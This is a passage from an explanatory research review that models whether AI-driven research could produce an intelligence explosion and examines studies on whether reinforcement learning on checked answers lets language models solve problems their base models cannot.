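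Writing the check can also be much of the work. Google DeepMind (2025) set up most of AlphaEvolve's mathematics experiments within hours, because the problems already came with a quantity to maximise or minimise. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who used AlphaEvolve on problems whose requirements were less clear at the start. They spent many months working out the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions, and often realised a constraint was missing only when they saw early results.

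## The view that returns fall at every round without stopping

In most loops, people still design the checks and supply harder problems when the old ones run out. AI systems may take over this work along with the rest of AI research. The research loop could then run without people, and its pace would depend on whether AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder. One view is that the difficulty of research grows faster than AI's ability to do it, so each improvement takes longer than the one before, but progress never reaches a ceiling.

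### A model of the research loop

The economist Charles Jones published the standard model of this process in 1995 to describe innovation in general. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. With S for the level of capability and R for research effort, it is

dS/dt = R^λ · S^(1−β)

Researchers usually measure S as software efficiency. If S doubles, developers can train an equally good model with half the computation. The left side is how fast S grows. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort increases progress. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles progress, but if λ is 0.4, it increases progress by only 32%, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.6, each doubling of S cuts the percentage gain from a given effort by about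 a third.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain the returns parameter, r = λ/β, as the number of times output doubles when research input doubles. If r is ⅔, effort has to double one and a half times for each doubling of S. While people do the research, a laboratory has to hire more of them to increase effort. Once AI does the research, better software supplies the effort, because doubling S halves the computation each AI researcher needs and the same chips can run twice as many. But this is only one doubling of effort, and the next doubling of S needs one and a half, so progress slows. If r is above 1, each doubling of S supplies more effort than the next one needs, and progress speeds up.

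If R grows in proportion to S, the equation becomes dS/dt = S^(1+λ−β). If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, each doubling takes 2^0.2 times as long as the last, or about 15% longer. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

| Improvement in S | Years if r = ⅔ | Years if r = 1 | Years if r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
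| 2 times | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 times | 6.7 | 5 | 3.9 |
| About 1,000 times | 20 | 10 | 5.8 |
| About 1 million times | 101 | 20 | 7.2 |
| About 1 billion times | 424 | 30 | 7.6 |

With r at ⅔, S grows as the fifth power of time, so it eventually passes any level. The amount added each year keeps rising, but the percentage growth shrinks. By contrast, the training loop's error rate settled at 4% however many rounds it ran. *The AI explosion might never happen* quotes Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, who calls this outcome a "software fizzle", meaning that each doubling takes longer than the last.

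If r stayed at 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years. No real system could do that, and Davidson expects returns to get worse before then. The value of r determines whether the pace rises or falls, but not where any ceiling is. A loop can therefore still reach a ceiling when r is above 1, and may never reach one even when r is below 1.

### How fast ideas get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. On its own, this shows only that β is above zero, though people often cite it as evidence against an intelligence explosion, a runaway increase in AI capability. The number of transistors still doubled about every two years, or about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled about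 four times. That makes r for chips about five. For the United States economy as a whole, the paper's estimates imply an r of about a third. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but r was above 1 only for chips.

Estimates for AI software fall between these. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, efficiency has tripled each year while research effort has also roughly tripled, which puts r at about 1. Writing for Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that r is probably somewhat higher. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) simulates a loop in which AI does all the research with a fixed supply of chips. It uses values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. If equal proportional steps across that range are equally likely, r has about a 58% chance of exceeding 1, but the range also includes values at which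 the loop slows down sharply.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that software could become about ten trillion times more efficient before hitting limits. If the loop starts at today's pace, tripling efficiency in a year, it would need about 1,700 years to reach those limits with r at ⅔ and about five years with r at 1.5. If the estimate is even roughly right, a slowing loop would not reach the limits soon.

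Individual improvements are easier to examine in small projects. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. They have made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* describes a study of the contest by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that a 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that fail. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already fast version, and they contributed only small improvements.

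Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent of this kind to a robot that helps to pick apples. Once the robot has cleared the branches it can reach, a second robot of the same height adds little, but a taller one may add a lot. Quickly diminishing returns from one generation of agents are therefore weak evidence about returns from the whole research loop, because the loop also produces the next generation.

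### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Most estimates of r come from years in which laboratories added researchers and chips at the same time. An AI system that takes over research would add an enormous amount of thinking but no chips at first. This matters because AI research uses chips mainly for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10% on the final training runs of models it released.

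Suppose thinking and experiments count equally, so that research effort is the square root of their product. With a fixed number of chips, doubling the amount of thinking raises effort by only 41%. The loop in the table with r at 1.5 would then behave as if r were 0.75, and its doublings would get slower instead of faster. If every idea needs a fixed amount of experimental computing, extra thinking stops helping altogether, and each doubling in that loop takes 32% longer than the last, though S still has no upper limit.

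Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily thinking and computing can replace each other. They collected data on researchers, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their simplest model, thinking replaced computing easily. When they allowed for experiments on the largest models getting more expensive as those models grow, they found that each was of little use without the other. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories give teams random amounts of staff and computing, or at least ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as much of either.

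A better researcher can use less compute on experiments, for example by stopping hopeless runs early or testing ideas on small models. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments. But an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and some improvements help only large models. Gundlach and colleagues, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, estimate that algorithms for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones.

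Cunningham and colleagues show why this matters with an extreme formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used for training. If T stays at 100, better algorithms raise capability until A reaches 100 and capability reaches 10,000. After that, further improvements to the algorithms add nothing. That would be a real ceiling, but buying more chips would raise it. The past may also be a poor guide, because developers perhaps found methods that suit large models as a result of building larger and larger ones. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have had reason to look for other methods.

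People can be a bottleneck, just as chips can. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) explains a model by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones in which growth accelerates only if machines do all the research. If the part left to people is important enough, growth stays steady. For example, if people must do a tenth of the work and machines do the rest instantly, research goes at most ten times faster.

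Some parts of AI development also have their own limits. Cunningham and colleagues point out that code already running at 50% of a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. If AI is good at improving such parts and poor at improving the rest, progress will speed up for a while and then slow down.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

The simple model assumes that research effort doubles whenever software efficiency doubles. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with measurable quantities. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI models into one score, and estimate from past models that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips as long as those 4.5 points make research at least twice as productive, which is a gain of about 15% per point.

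Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has recently been about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster. Staff at Anthropic have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is probably getting stronger.

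The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. A higher rate means past research effort achieved more, so r is higher and each point needs to add less. Research effort is assumed to triple every year throughout the table.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
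| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times, as in the calibration | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would be enough. This doesn't mean AI progress is already sustaining itself, because the highest estimate covers more than the first stage of training, and research effort may also have grown faster than threefold. But the margin is too small for such rough data to settle the question. METR (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

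Feedback that is too weak to sustain growth on its own can still speed up progress considerably. The strength of the feedback loop can be written as k, with growth becoming self-sustaining at k = 1. If k stays constant, feedback in the long run multiplies the growth that comes from adding chips and people by 1/(1−k). Cunningham and colleagues' figures give a k of about 0.56, which would make progress 2.3 times as fast as it would be without feedback. A k of 0.9 would make it ten times as fast. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) discusses METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. A loop with k below 1 could produce that speedup, so the finding would not by itself show that the loop sustains itself.

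This faster pace lasts only while the inputs keep growing. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022. If that growth stopped, each doubling in a loop with k below 1 would again take longer than the last.

### Naam's argument

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, estimates in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that k is 0.1 to 0.2. Feedback at that level would add only 11% to 25% to the pace of progress, and the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects very fast progress from AI, but no explosion without a conceptual breakthrough.

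One of his reasons is that research output grows much more slowly than AI use. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he notes that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If that relationship held, a laboratory would need more than 1,000 times as many tokens to double its experiments.

When the gain in productivity is this small, Cunningham and colleagues' condition gives much the same range as Naam's. If AI had made research 1.6 times as productive over the same 16 ECI points, productivity would have risen by about 3% per point, a fifth of what the loop needs. A gain of 1.3 times would give about a tenth. Technical workers surveyed by METR put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times, which would leave the loop about 3.5 to 7 times too weak. Naam's estimate and Cunningham and colleagues' therefore differ by no more than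 current estimates of how much AI helps researchers.

However, the number of experiments is a poor measure of that help. OpenAI's researchers had a limited supply of chips, and that limit, rather than any weakness in the AI, may be why the increase was small. The researchers may also have chosen their experiments better than before. And when tokens are cheap, people use them on low-value tasks, which makes the return on each token look worse without slowing the research.

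Naam also uses OpenAI's records of how often its models finished research tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded 86% of the time. At that rate, they would complete ten such tasks in a row only 22% of the time. He estimates that OpenAI's models could do research tasks of about 15 minutes with 80% reliability, and that this task length hardly changed over the first seven months of 2026. From scores on standard tests, he would have expected about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from that period. The *AI 2027* scenario forecast about 11 hours for July 2026.

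These comparisons use different kinds of task, as Naam acknowledges. Staff may also have stepped in to save time when a model would eventually have succeeded on its own, and they may have given better models harder work. Still, a gap of 16 to 44 times is large enough to be good evidence that test scores overstate how much research AI can do without help. It is weaker evidence about r, because a model that needs help every 15 minutes can still make its users much faster.

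### Whether the choice of scale decides the result

Naam also argues that training and thinking time bring steeply diminishing returns. One objection is that the same models can appear to show diminishing, constant or increasing returns, depending on the scales used for compute and capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that every tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 ECI points. On a graph with ordinary units of compute along the bottom, the curve flattens. If each step along the bottom is a tenfold increase instead, the same data form a straight line. And if capability is the exponential of the ECI, as in their equations, it grows as compute to the power 6.5, so doubling compute multiplies capability by about 90.

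A contributor to the discussion of *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* adds that scores on tests with a maximum would flatten in much the same way no matter how fast AI was improving.

This is a fair objection to arguments from the shape of a curve, but it does not affect the estimate of the loop's strength. If someone redefined the ECI so that every old point counted as two new ones, a doubling of efficiency would add nine points instead of 4.5, but each point would be worth half as much extra research, so the product would stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues make this point about their own condition. The loop starts and ends with efficiency, so the scale used for capability in between cancels out. The loop's strength still depends on how much more research a better model produces, which nobody has yet measured well.

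### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, expects AI to become central to building AI without setting off a runaway loop. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he argues that the idea of such a loop assumes that models can keep improving themselves, that each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last, and that the process loses no efficiency as it goes. He thinks friction undermines all three assumptions. As developers use more computing power and more agents on a problem, they get more repetition and waste.

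Lambert argues that AI can automate only narrow parts of the research. An agent can work overnight to lower a model's test loss, the error in its predictions on text it has not seen. But a model with a lower loss is not always more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together and track many measures at once, which he considers a very different skill. He says over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in the last 1% to 3% of performance, where improving one area can easily damage another.

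Lambert also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who held that each step towards understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Allen's evidence included the number of patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak support because patents differ greatly in value, and nobody in those years could get more inventors by making each one cheaper.

Lambert expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential curve. The implications depend on the scale. If S grew in a straight line with AI doing the research, β would have to be 1 greater than λ. With λ at 0.4, that would put r at about 0.29, less than half the value in the slow case above. But a straight line on the ECI, rising one point a month, would mean that software and computing together became about six times more effective every year.

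### The case for acceleration

People who expect an intelligence explosion mostly accept that ideas get harder to find, but they argue that the supply of researchers would grow even faster. Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes the writer and interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because it would work ten times as fast and never stop. Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where models improved very quickly once they could practise on problems whose answers a program could check.

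The comparison works for tasks such as speeding up a piece of code, where a result takes minutes to test. It is less convincing for a new way of training a large model, where the test is an expensive experiment and a good result on one measure may hide a loss on others. Lambert's argument is closely related here to the dispute about computing, because a researcher who works 50 times as fast but waits just as long for each result is not 50 times as productive.

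The two sides also differ about λ. According to Naam, Eth and Davidson assume in an illustrative model that doubling the number of researchers doubles their output, while in a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Naam believes, partly because of experiments with parallel agents, that adding AI researchers has a far smaller effect. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Smith also discusses, are sceptical because each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before. But r can be above 1 while costs rise, as it was for computer chips.

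Forethought's case rests on hardware as well as software, since AI could also design better chips and help build more of them. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought considers it very likely that progress would eventually accelerate if AI automated software, chip design and chip production. More chips would also relieve the shortage of computing power for experiments, though factories take much longer to build than programs.

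Delays can limit growth even when r is well above 1. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth cannot become infinite at a fixed date unless the time each loop takes rapidly approaches zero, though it could still be faster than exponential. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also includes a delay between an improvement and the extra research it makes possible. In the example with r at 1.5, the 21st doubling would have to take only about 23 days. If training and testing a new model took three months, the loop could not run that fast, however good its researchers were.

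## Whether reinforcement learning extends what a language model can solve

Reinforcement learning on checked answers is a good test of these views because it adds an outside check to a language model that already knows a great deal. If the check lets the model keep finding new solutions, training should let it solve problems that its base model can't. If training only makes the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, the base model should solve as many problems once it has enough attempts. Since 2025, researchers have published evidence for both views.

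### How training on checked answers works

The model writes a group of solutions to each problem, often eight, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. In GRPO, a popular training algorithm, how much more or less likely each solution becomes depends on how it compares with the rest of its group:

adjustment = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

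If one solution in eight is correct, it gets an adjustment of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38, so a rare success has a large effect. If all eight fail, every adjustment is zero because every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, calculate how often a group of solutions is useful, meaning that it contains both successes and failures. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the probability that a group of G solutions is useful is 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G. For groups of eight, this is 99% when the model is right half the time and less than 1% when it is right once in 1,000 attempts. Training therefore can't start from problems the model never solves. The model may still get better at them if what it learns from easier problems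 carries over.

### The base model catches up

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion on six sets of mathematics problems. They also tested other models on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

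In one run, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it during training on those problems and 821 new ones.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
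| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On new problems, the first 150 training steps added 15 points to first-attempt accuracy, the next 150 added two, and the last 150 added about one. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising much faster, so by then the model was mostly learning those particular problems. Meanwhile, it slowly lost the ability to solve some problems that the base model could solve within 256 attempts.

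The two models also solved largely the same problems. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed.

Less varied output explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of the trained model's output to match the base model's, the trained model did slightly better with many attempts but still fell behind. They also tried six training algorithms, which gave similar results. With each, the trained model's first-attempt accuracy was more than 40 points below the base model's accuracy with 256 attempts. So even if the base model sets a limit, current training falls well short of it.

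A small model trained on a stronger model's written solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. This shows that training can extend what a small model can solve, but this model needed solutions from a stronger one.

### When the reasoning must also be right

Wen and colleagues think lucky guesses account for much of the crossing. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, using their measure CoT-Pass@K, which counts a correct answer only if the reasoning is also correct. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged the reasoning. When only answers were scored, the base model caught up, as it had in Yue and colleagues' tests. With the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even at 1,024 attempts. The gap was especially large on the 2025 problems, which the base model could not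 have memorised because they appeared after its training data ended.

The trained model had little advantage on two easier problem sets, where the base model quickly found sound solutions. It had no advantage on Minerva, which includes many physics questions unlike those it was trained on.

Wen and colleagues prove that rewarding correct answers should, on average, improve a model's reasoning, as long as sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Suppose sound solutions are right 90% of the time and unsound ones 20%. The sound ones then earn more than the group average, so training makes them more likely, even though nobody has checked the reasoning. But some unsound solutions also earn a reward. After 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but many of those solutions still contained mistakes.

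Yue and colleagues had checked by hand the reasoning on the hardest AIME problems that each 7-billion-parameter model solved. The base model produced at least one sound solution for five of six problems, and the trained model did so for four of six. That sample is too small to contradict Wen and colleagues, who tested far more solutions but relied on an AI judge. A judge that learned from long, careful solutions may also favour the trained model's style. Guessing probably inflates the base model's AIME scores, but it can't explain why the base model also overtakes the trained model in programming when both get enough attempts, because guesses rarely pass there.

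### Problems gained and problems lost

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models by counting the questions that both solved, that only one solved, and that neither solved. Each model had up to 8,192 attempts per question in mathematics and at least 1,024 in most other subjects.

| Trained model | Both | Only after training | Only before training | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
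| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Some of this is chance, since a model that solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average has a 37% chance of missing it in any one run of that length. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain ProRL's 175 losses against 48 gains, though it could explain the difference for Phi-4. The models also kept far more questions than they lost, and training made many of those they kept far easier. On one graph-colouring task, first-attempt accuracy rose from 12% to 96%, though the models before and after training both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts.

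The ProRL model is an important case because its developers had argued that reinforcement learning does extend what a model can solve. They suspected that earlier studies had kept to one subject and stopped before real exploration could begin. So they trained a small model for much longer, on many kinds of task, and periodically reset the reference model that training keeps the small model close to. They reported new patterns of reasoning but acknowledged that some results with many attempts per problem had worsened. Four of them also worked on *The Invisible Leash*.

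Wu and colleagues' counts support the narrower claim that long training can add solutions on some tasks while removing them on others, with a net loss in this case. Of the 48 questions that only the trained ProRL model solved, 39 were outside mathematics. An earlier version kept its lead over the base model on three kinds of puzzle up to the largest number of attempts tested. But on a leg-counting puzzle, it led by 28% to 4% on the first attempt and trailed by 30% to 40% after 1,024.

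A model can be trained without losing rare solutions. Wu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with ordinary training on written solutions, using the same base model and problems. Ordinary training kept or raised the number of questions solved within 256 attempts on all six tests, while reinforcement learning lowered it on four. On Minerva, reinforcement learning solved more questions on the first attempt (41% versus 36%) but fewer within 256 attempts (55% versus 67%).

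### Rewards that carry no information

Some of the improvement in these models doesn't depend on the check. Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards contain no information about which solutions are right, so most of that gain must have come from abilities the model already had.

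*Checking the Checkers* describes three explanations for why the model improved when trained with random rewards. The first is that clipping, which limits how much each update can change the model, may favour habits that are already strong. This model often solved problems in the style of computer code, which worked well for it. The second is contamination, meaning that the model had memorised test problems during earlier training. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The third is that strong models improve under random rewards regardless of clipping or contamination.

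*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that random rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that training with random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are, and that this can't replace a real reward signal. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, and Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

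Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports an experiment in which an OLMo 2 model practised on questions made of random word fragments, again with random rewards. Each question came after an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning. After 500 steps, the model's accuracy on real problems had risen from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The practice questions contained no mathematics, and the gain depended on keeping the instruction. Perhaps the model had just become more likely to work through maths questions.

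A large gain in first-attempt accuracy is therefore weak evidence of new reasoning, particularly on problems published before the model was trained. Correct rewards still matter, because only they gave stable gains on problems the model could not have seen in training.

### Better sampling without training

If training only sharpens, a good enough way of sampling from the base model should give the same results. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du report that it does. They raise the probability of each complete solution to a power, often 4, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. In the earlier geometry example, the diagram solution had a probability of 36% and each of three algebra solutions had 20%. A power of 4 raises the diagram solution's probability to about 78%.

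A later paper also called *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) explains how this differs from lowering the randomness setting, which sharpens each word separately. In the same example, raising the probabilities at each step to the fourth power would make the model start with algebra 84% of the time, and the probability of the diagram solution would fall to 16%. Sharpening whole solutions avoids that mistake, but computing their probabilities exactly is impractical. Karan and Du therefore rewrite parts of a solution repeatedly and tend to keep the versions to which the model assigns a higher probability.

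The original procedure reportedly matches a leading reinforcement learning method on single attempts, and sometimes beats it, without training or an outside check. It is slow, but *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster and does at least as well in 13 of 16 tests.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared sampling methods on the base version of Qwen3-4B with the same model after reinforcement learning, and found that their results did not match in every case.

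| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 71.1% | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| Base model, likeliest word each time | 71.8% | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Base model, Karan and Du's sampling | 73.5% | 9.6% | 13.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 84.4% | 23.1% | 22.9% |

Better sampling recovered a small part of the gain from training on MATH-500. On AIME, it did no better overall than choosing the most likely word each time. The limit on answer length may have hurt its results, since the share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. Still, sharpening the base model does not appear to explain most of this model's gain from training.

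Zhang and colleagues then looked for the words that accounted for the trained model's higher accuracy. They compared the two models' preferred next word at every point in a solution, used the trained model's choice where the two differed, and let the base model write the rest. The base model wrote 96% of the text, yet first-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, alone raised accuracy to 13.2%. The combination also kept more variety, and with 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

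Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, report similarly sparse changes inside the network. They traced which attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words, were active while the model solved problems. GRPO activated a small number of new heads and later dropped many of them, while training on written solutions added many that stayed active. They see this as one reason reinforcement learning often stays within the base model's abilities.

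But sparse changes can have large effects. A typical combined solution in Zhang and colleagues' experiment was about 6,200 word pieces long, so 4% of it is roughly 250 choices. The base model's most likely word piece was different at each of these points, so its chance of making the trained model's choice was less than half each time. Its chance of making all 250 in a single attempt was therefore less than 1 in 10^75. The base model could solve the problem without matching every choice, but many small improvements can add up to a solution that it would almost never produce.

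### A twenty-step problem

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, all of which must be right, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right half the time solves the problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, the model solves the problem about 36% of the time.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of solving the problem | Chance of a success in 1,024 attempts |
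|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 1 in 1,253 | 56% |
| 80% | 1 in 87 | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 36% | over 99.9% |

Reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve a problem that the base model fails in any practical test, even if training only made the model more reliable at steps it could already take. The view that training only strengthens existing abilities and the view that it extends what a model can solve can therefore both be right about the same model.

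A model can learn to solve 20-step problems without solving one during training, by practicing on shorter problems. If each step succeeds 50% of the time, only about one in 131,000 groups of eight attempts at a 20-step problem would contain a success, compared with 40% of groups for a four-step problem. If practice on short problems makes each step more reliable, some attempts at longer problems will start to succeed, and the next round can train on those problems.

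How far this goes depends on the error rate per step. Suppose a problem counts as within reach if the model solves it once in 1,000 attempts. A model with 50% accuracy per step can then reach problems of about 10 steps. At 95% it can reach about 135 steps, and at 99% nearly 690. Halving the error rate roughly doubles this length, so shrinking gains in accuracy can still bring steadily longer problems within reach. But the length would stop growing if the error rate stopped falling. If errors settled at 4% per step, as in the earlier worked example, the limit would be about 170 steps.

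In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this idea. They invented four small systems of symbols, each with its own rules. In one, the model combines the positions of three lettered rotors, and in another it simplifies knitting instructions in which opposite stitches cancel. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models for 100 steps on single operations only, then tested them on problems with two to five operations.

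The base model had failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6% of them at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60% on the ones they solved. The success rate on whole problems also correlated with the product of the success rates on the individual operations, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. This is good evidence that getting better at single steps can let a model solve longer problems without practicing on them.

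Failing 128 times is limited evidence that the longer problems had been out of reach, because a model that does so probably has a true success rate below about 2.3%, which may not be zero. Wang and colleagues illustrate their argument with a five-step problem in which the base model has a 30% chance of getting each step right. The model would solve it about once in 400 attempts, so 1,024 attempts would include at least one success 92% of the time. Much longer problems would give a clearer result. The training also made Llama and Gemma lose some of the single operations they had already mastered.

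Other researchers trained models to combine skills directly. Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe models that learn to compute f(g(x)) by reinforcement learning when they can already compute f and g separately. Wang and colleagues report substantial gains with repeated attempts in this and related work, including studies of the number game Countdown. These artificial tasks let researchers know which skills a model started with, whereas nobody can list those skills for ordinary mathematics.

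### Training at the edge of what the model can solve

Cai and colleagues built a training method around problems that the model can barely solve or narrowly fails to solve. Before each of three rounds, they gave the model 256 attempts at every training problem. They chose problems it solved only after more than 32 attempts, and some it never solved, and had a teacher model write solutions to 20 to 43 of them. The model first learned from those solutions, then did ordinary reinforcement learning on a wider range of problems suited to its level.

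The method was tested on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Averaged over two years of AIME and MATH-500, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points with the method and fell by half a point with ordinary reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME, for example, Qwen2.5-7B went from 40% to 52% with the method and fell to 27% with ordinary reinforcement learning.

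Cai and colleagues also report that 226 (42%) of the 538 test problems the base models had failed became solvable. They count 86 failures for one model, but its scores imply about 53. Excluding that model lowers the share only to 38%. Some of the base models also did surprisingly badly, which is a more serious problem. A DeepSeek model scored zero on its first attempt at the 2024 AIME and solved only 17% of the problems within 256 attempts, although Wen and colleagues had trusted the same model to judge solutions to that competition. Something in the set-up may have stopped it from finishing its answers, in which case some of the gain could come from learning to finish.

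The teacher's solutions also make it hard to tell what reinforcement learning contributed. Though few, they targeted the problems that gave no training signal, and Cai and colleagues did not test the solutions without reinforcement learning. Their result shows that a little outside help can extend what a model can solve, but not that a model can do this alone.

For three of the models, they also recorded how many of the 1,948 training problems remained unsolved within 256 attempts after each round.

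| Model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61 | 49 | 46 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 113 | 41 | 43 | 45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88 | 71 | 58 | 48 |

The two older models made nearly all their progress in the first round. Qwen3-8B kept improving, solving a net 17 more problems in the first round, 13 in the second and 10 in the third. Its gains were shrinking too, but three rounds are too few to tell whether it was approaching a limit.

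### Harder problems, combined skills and new methods

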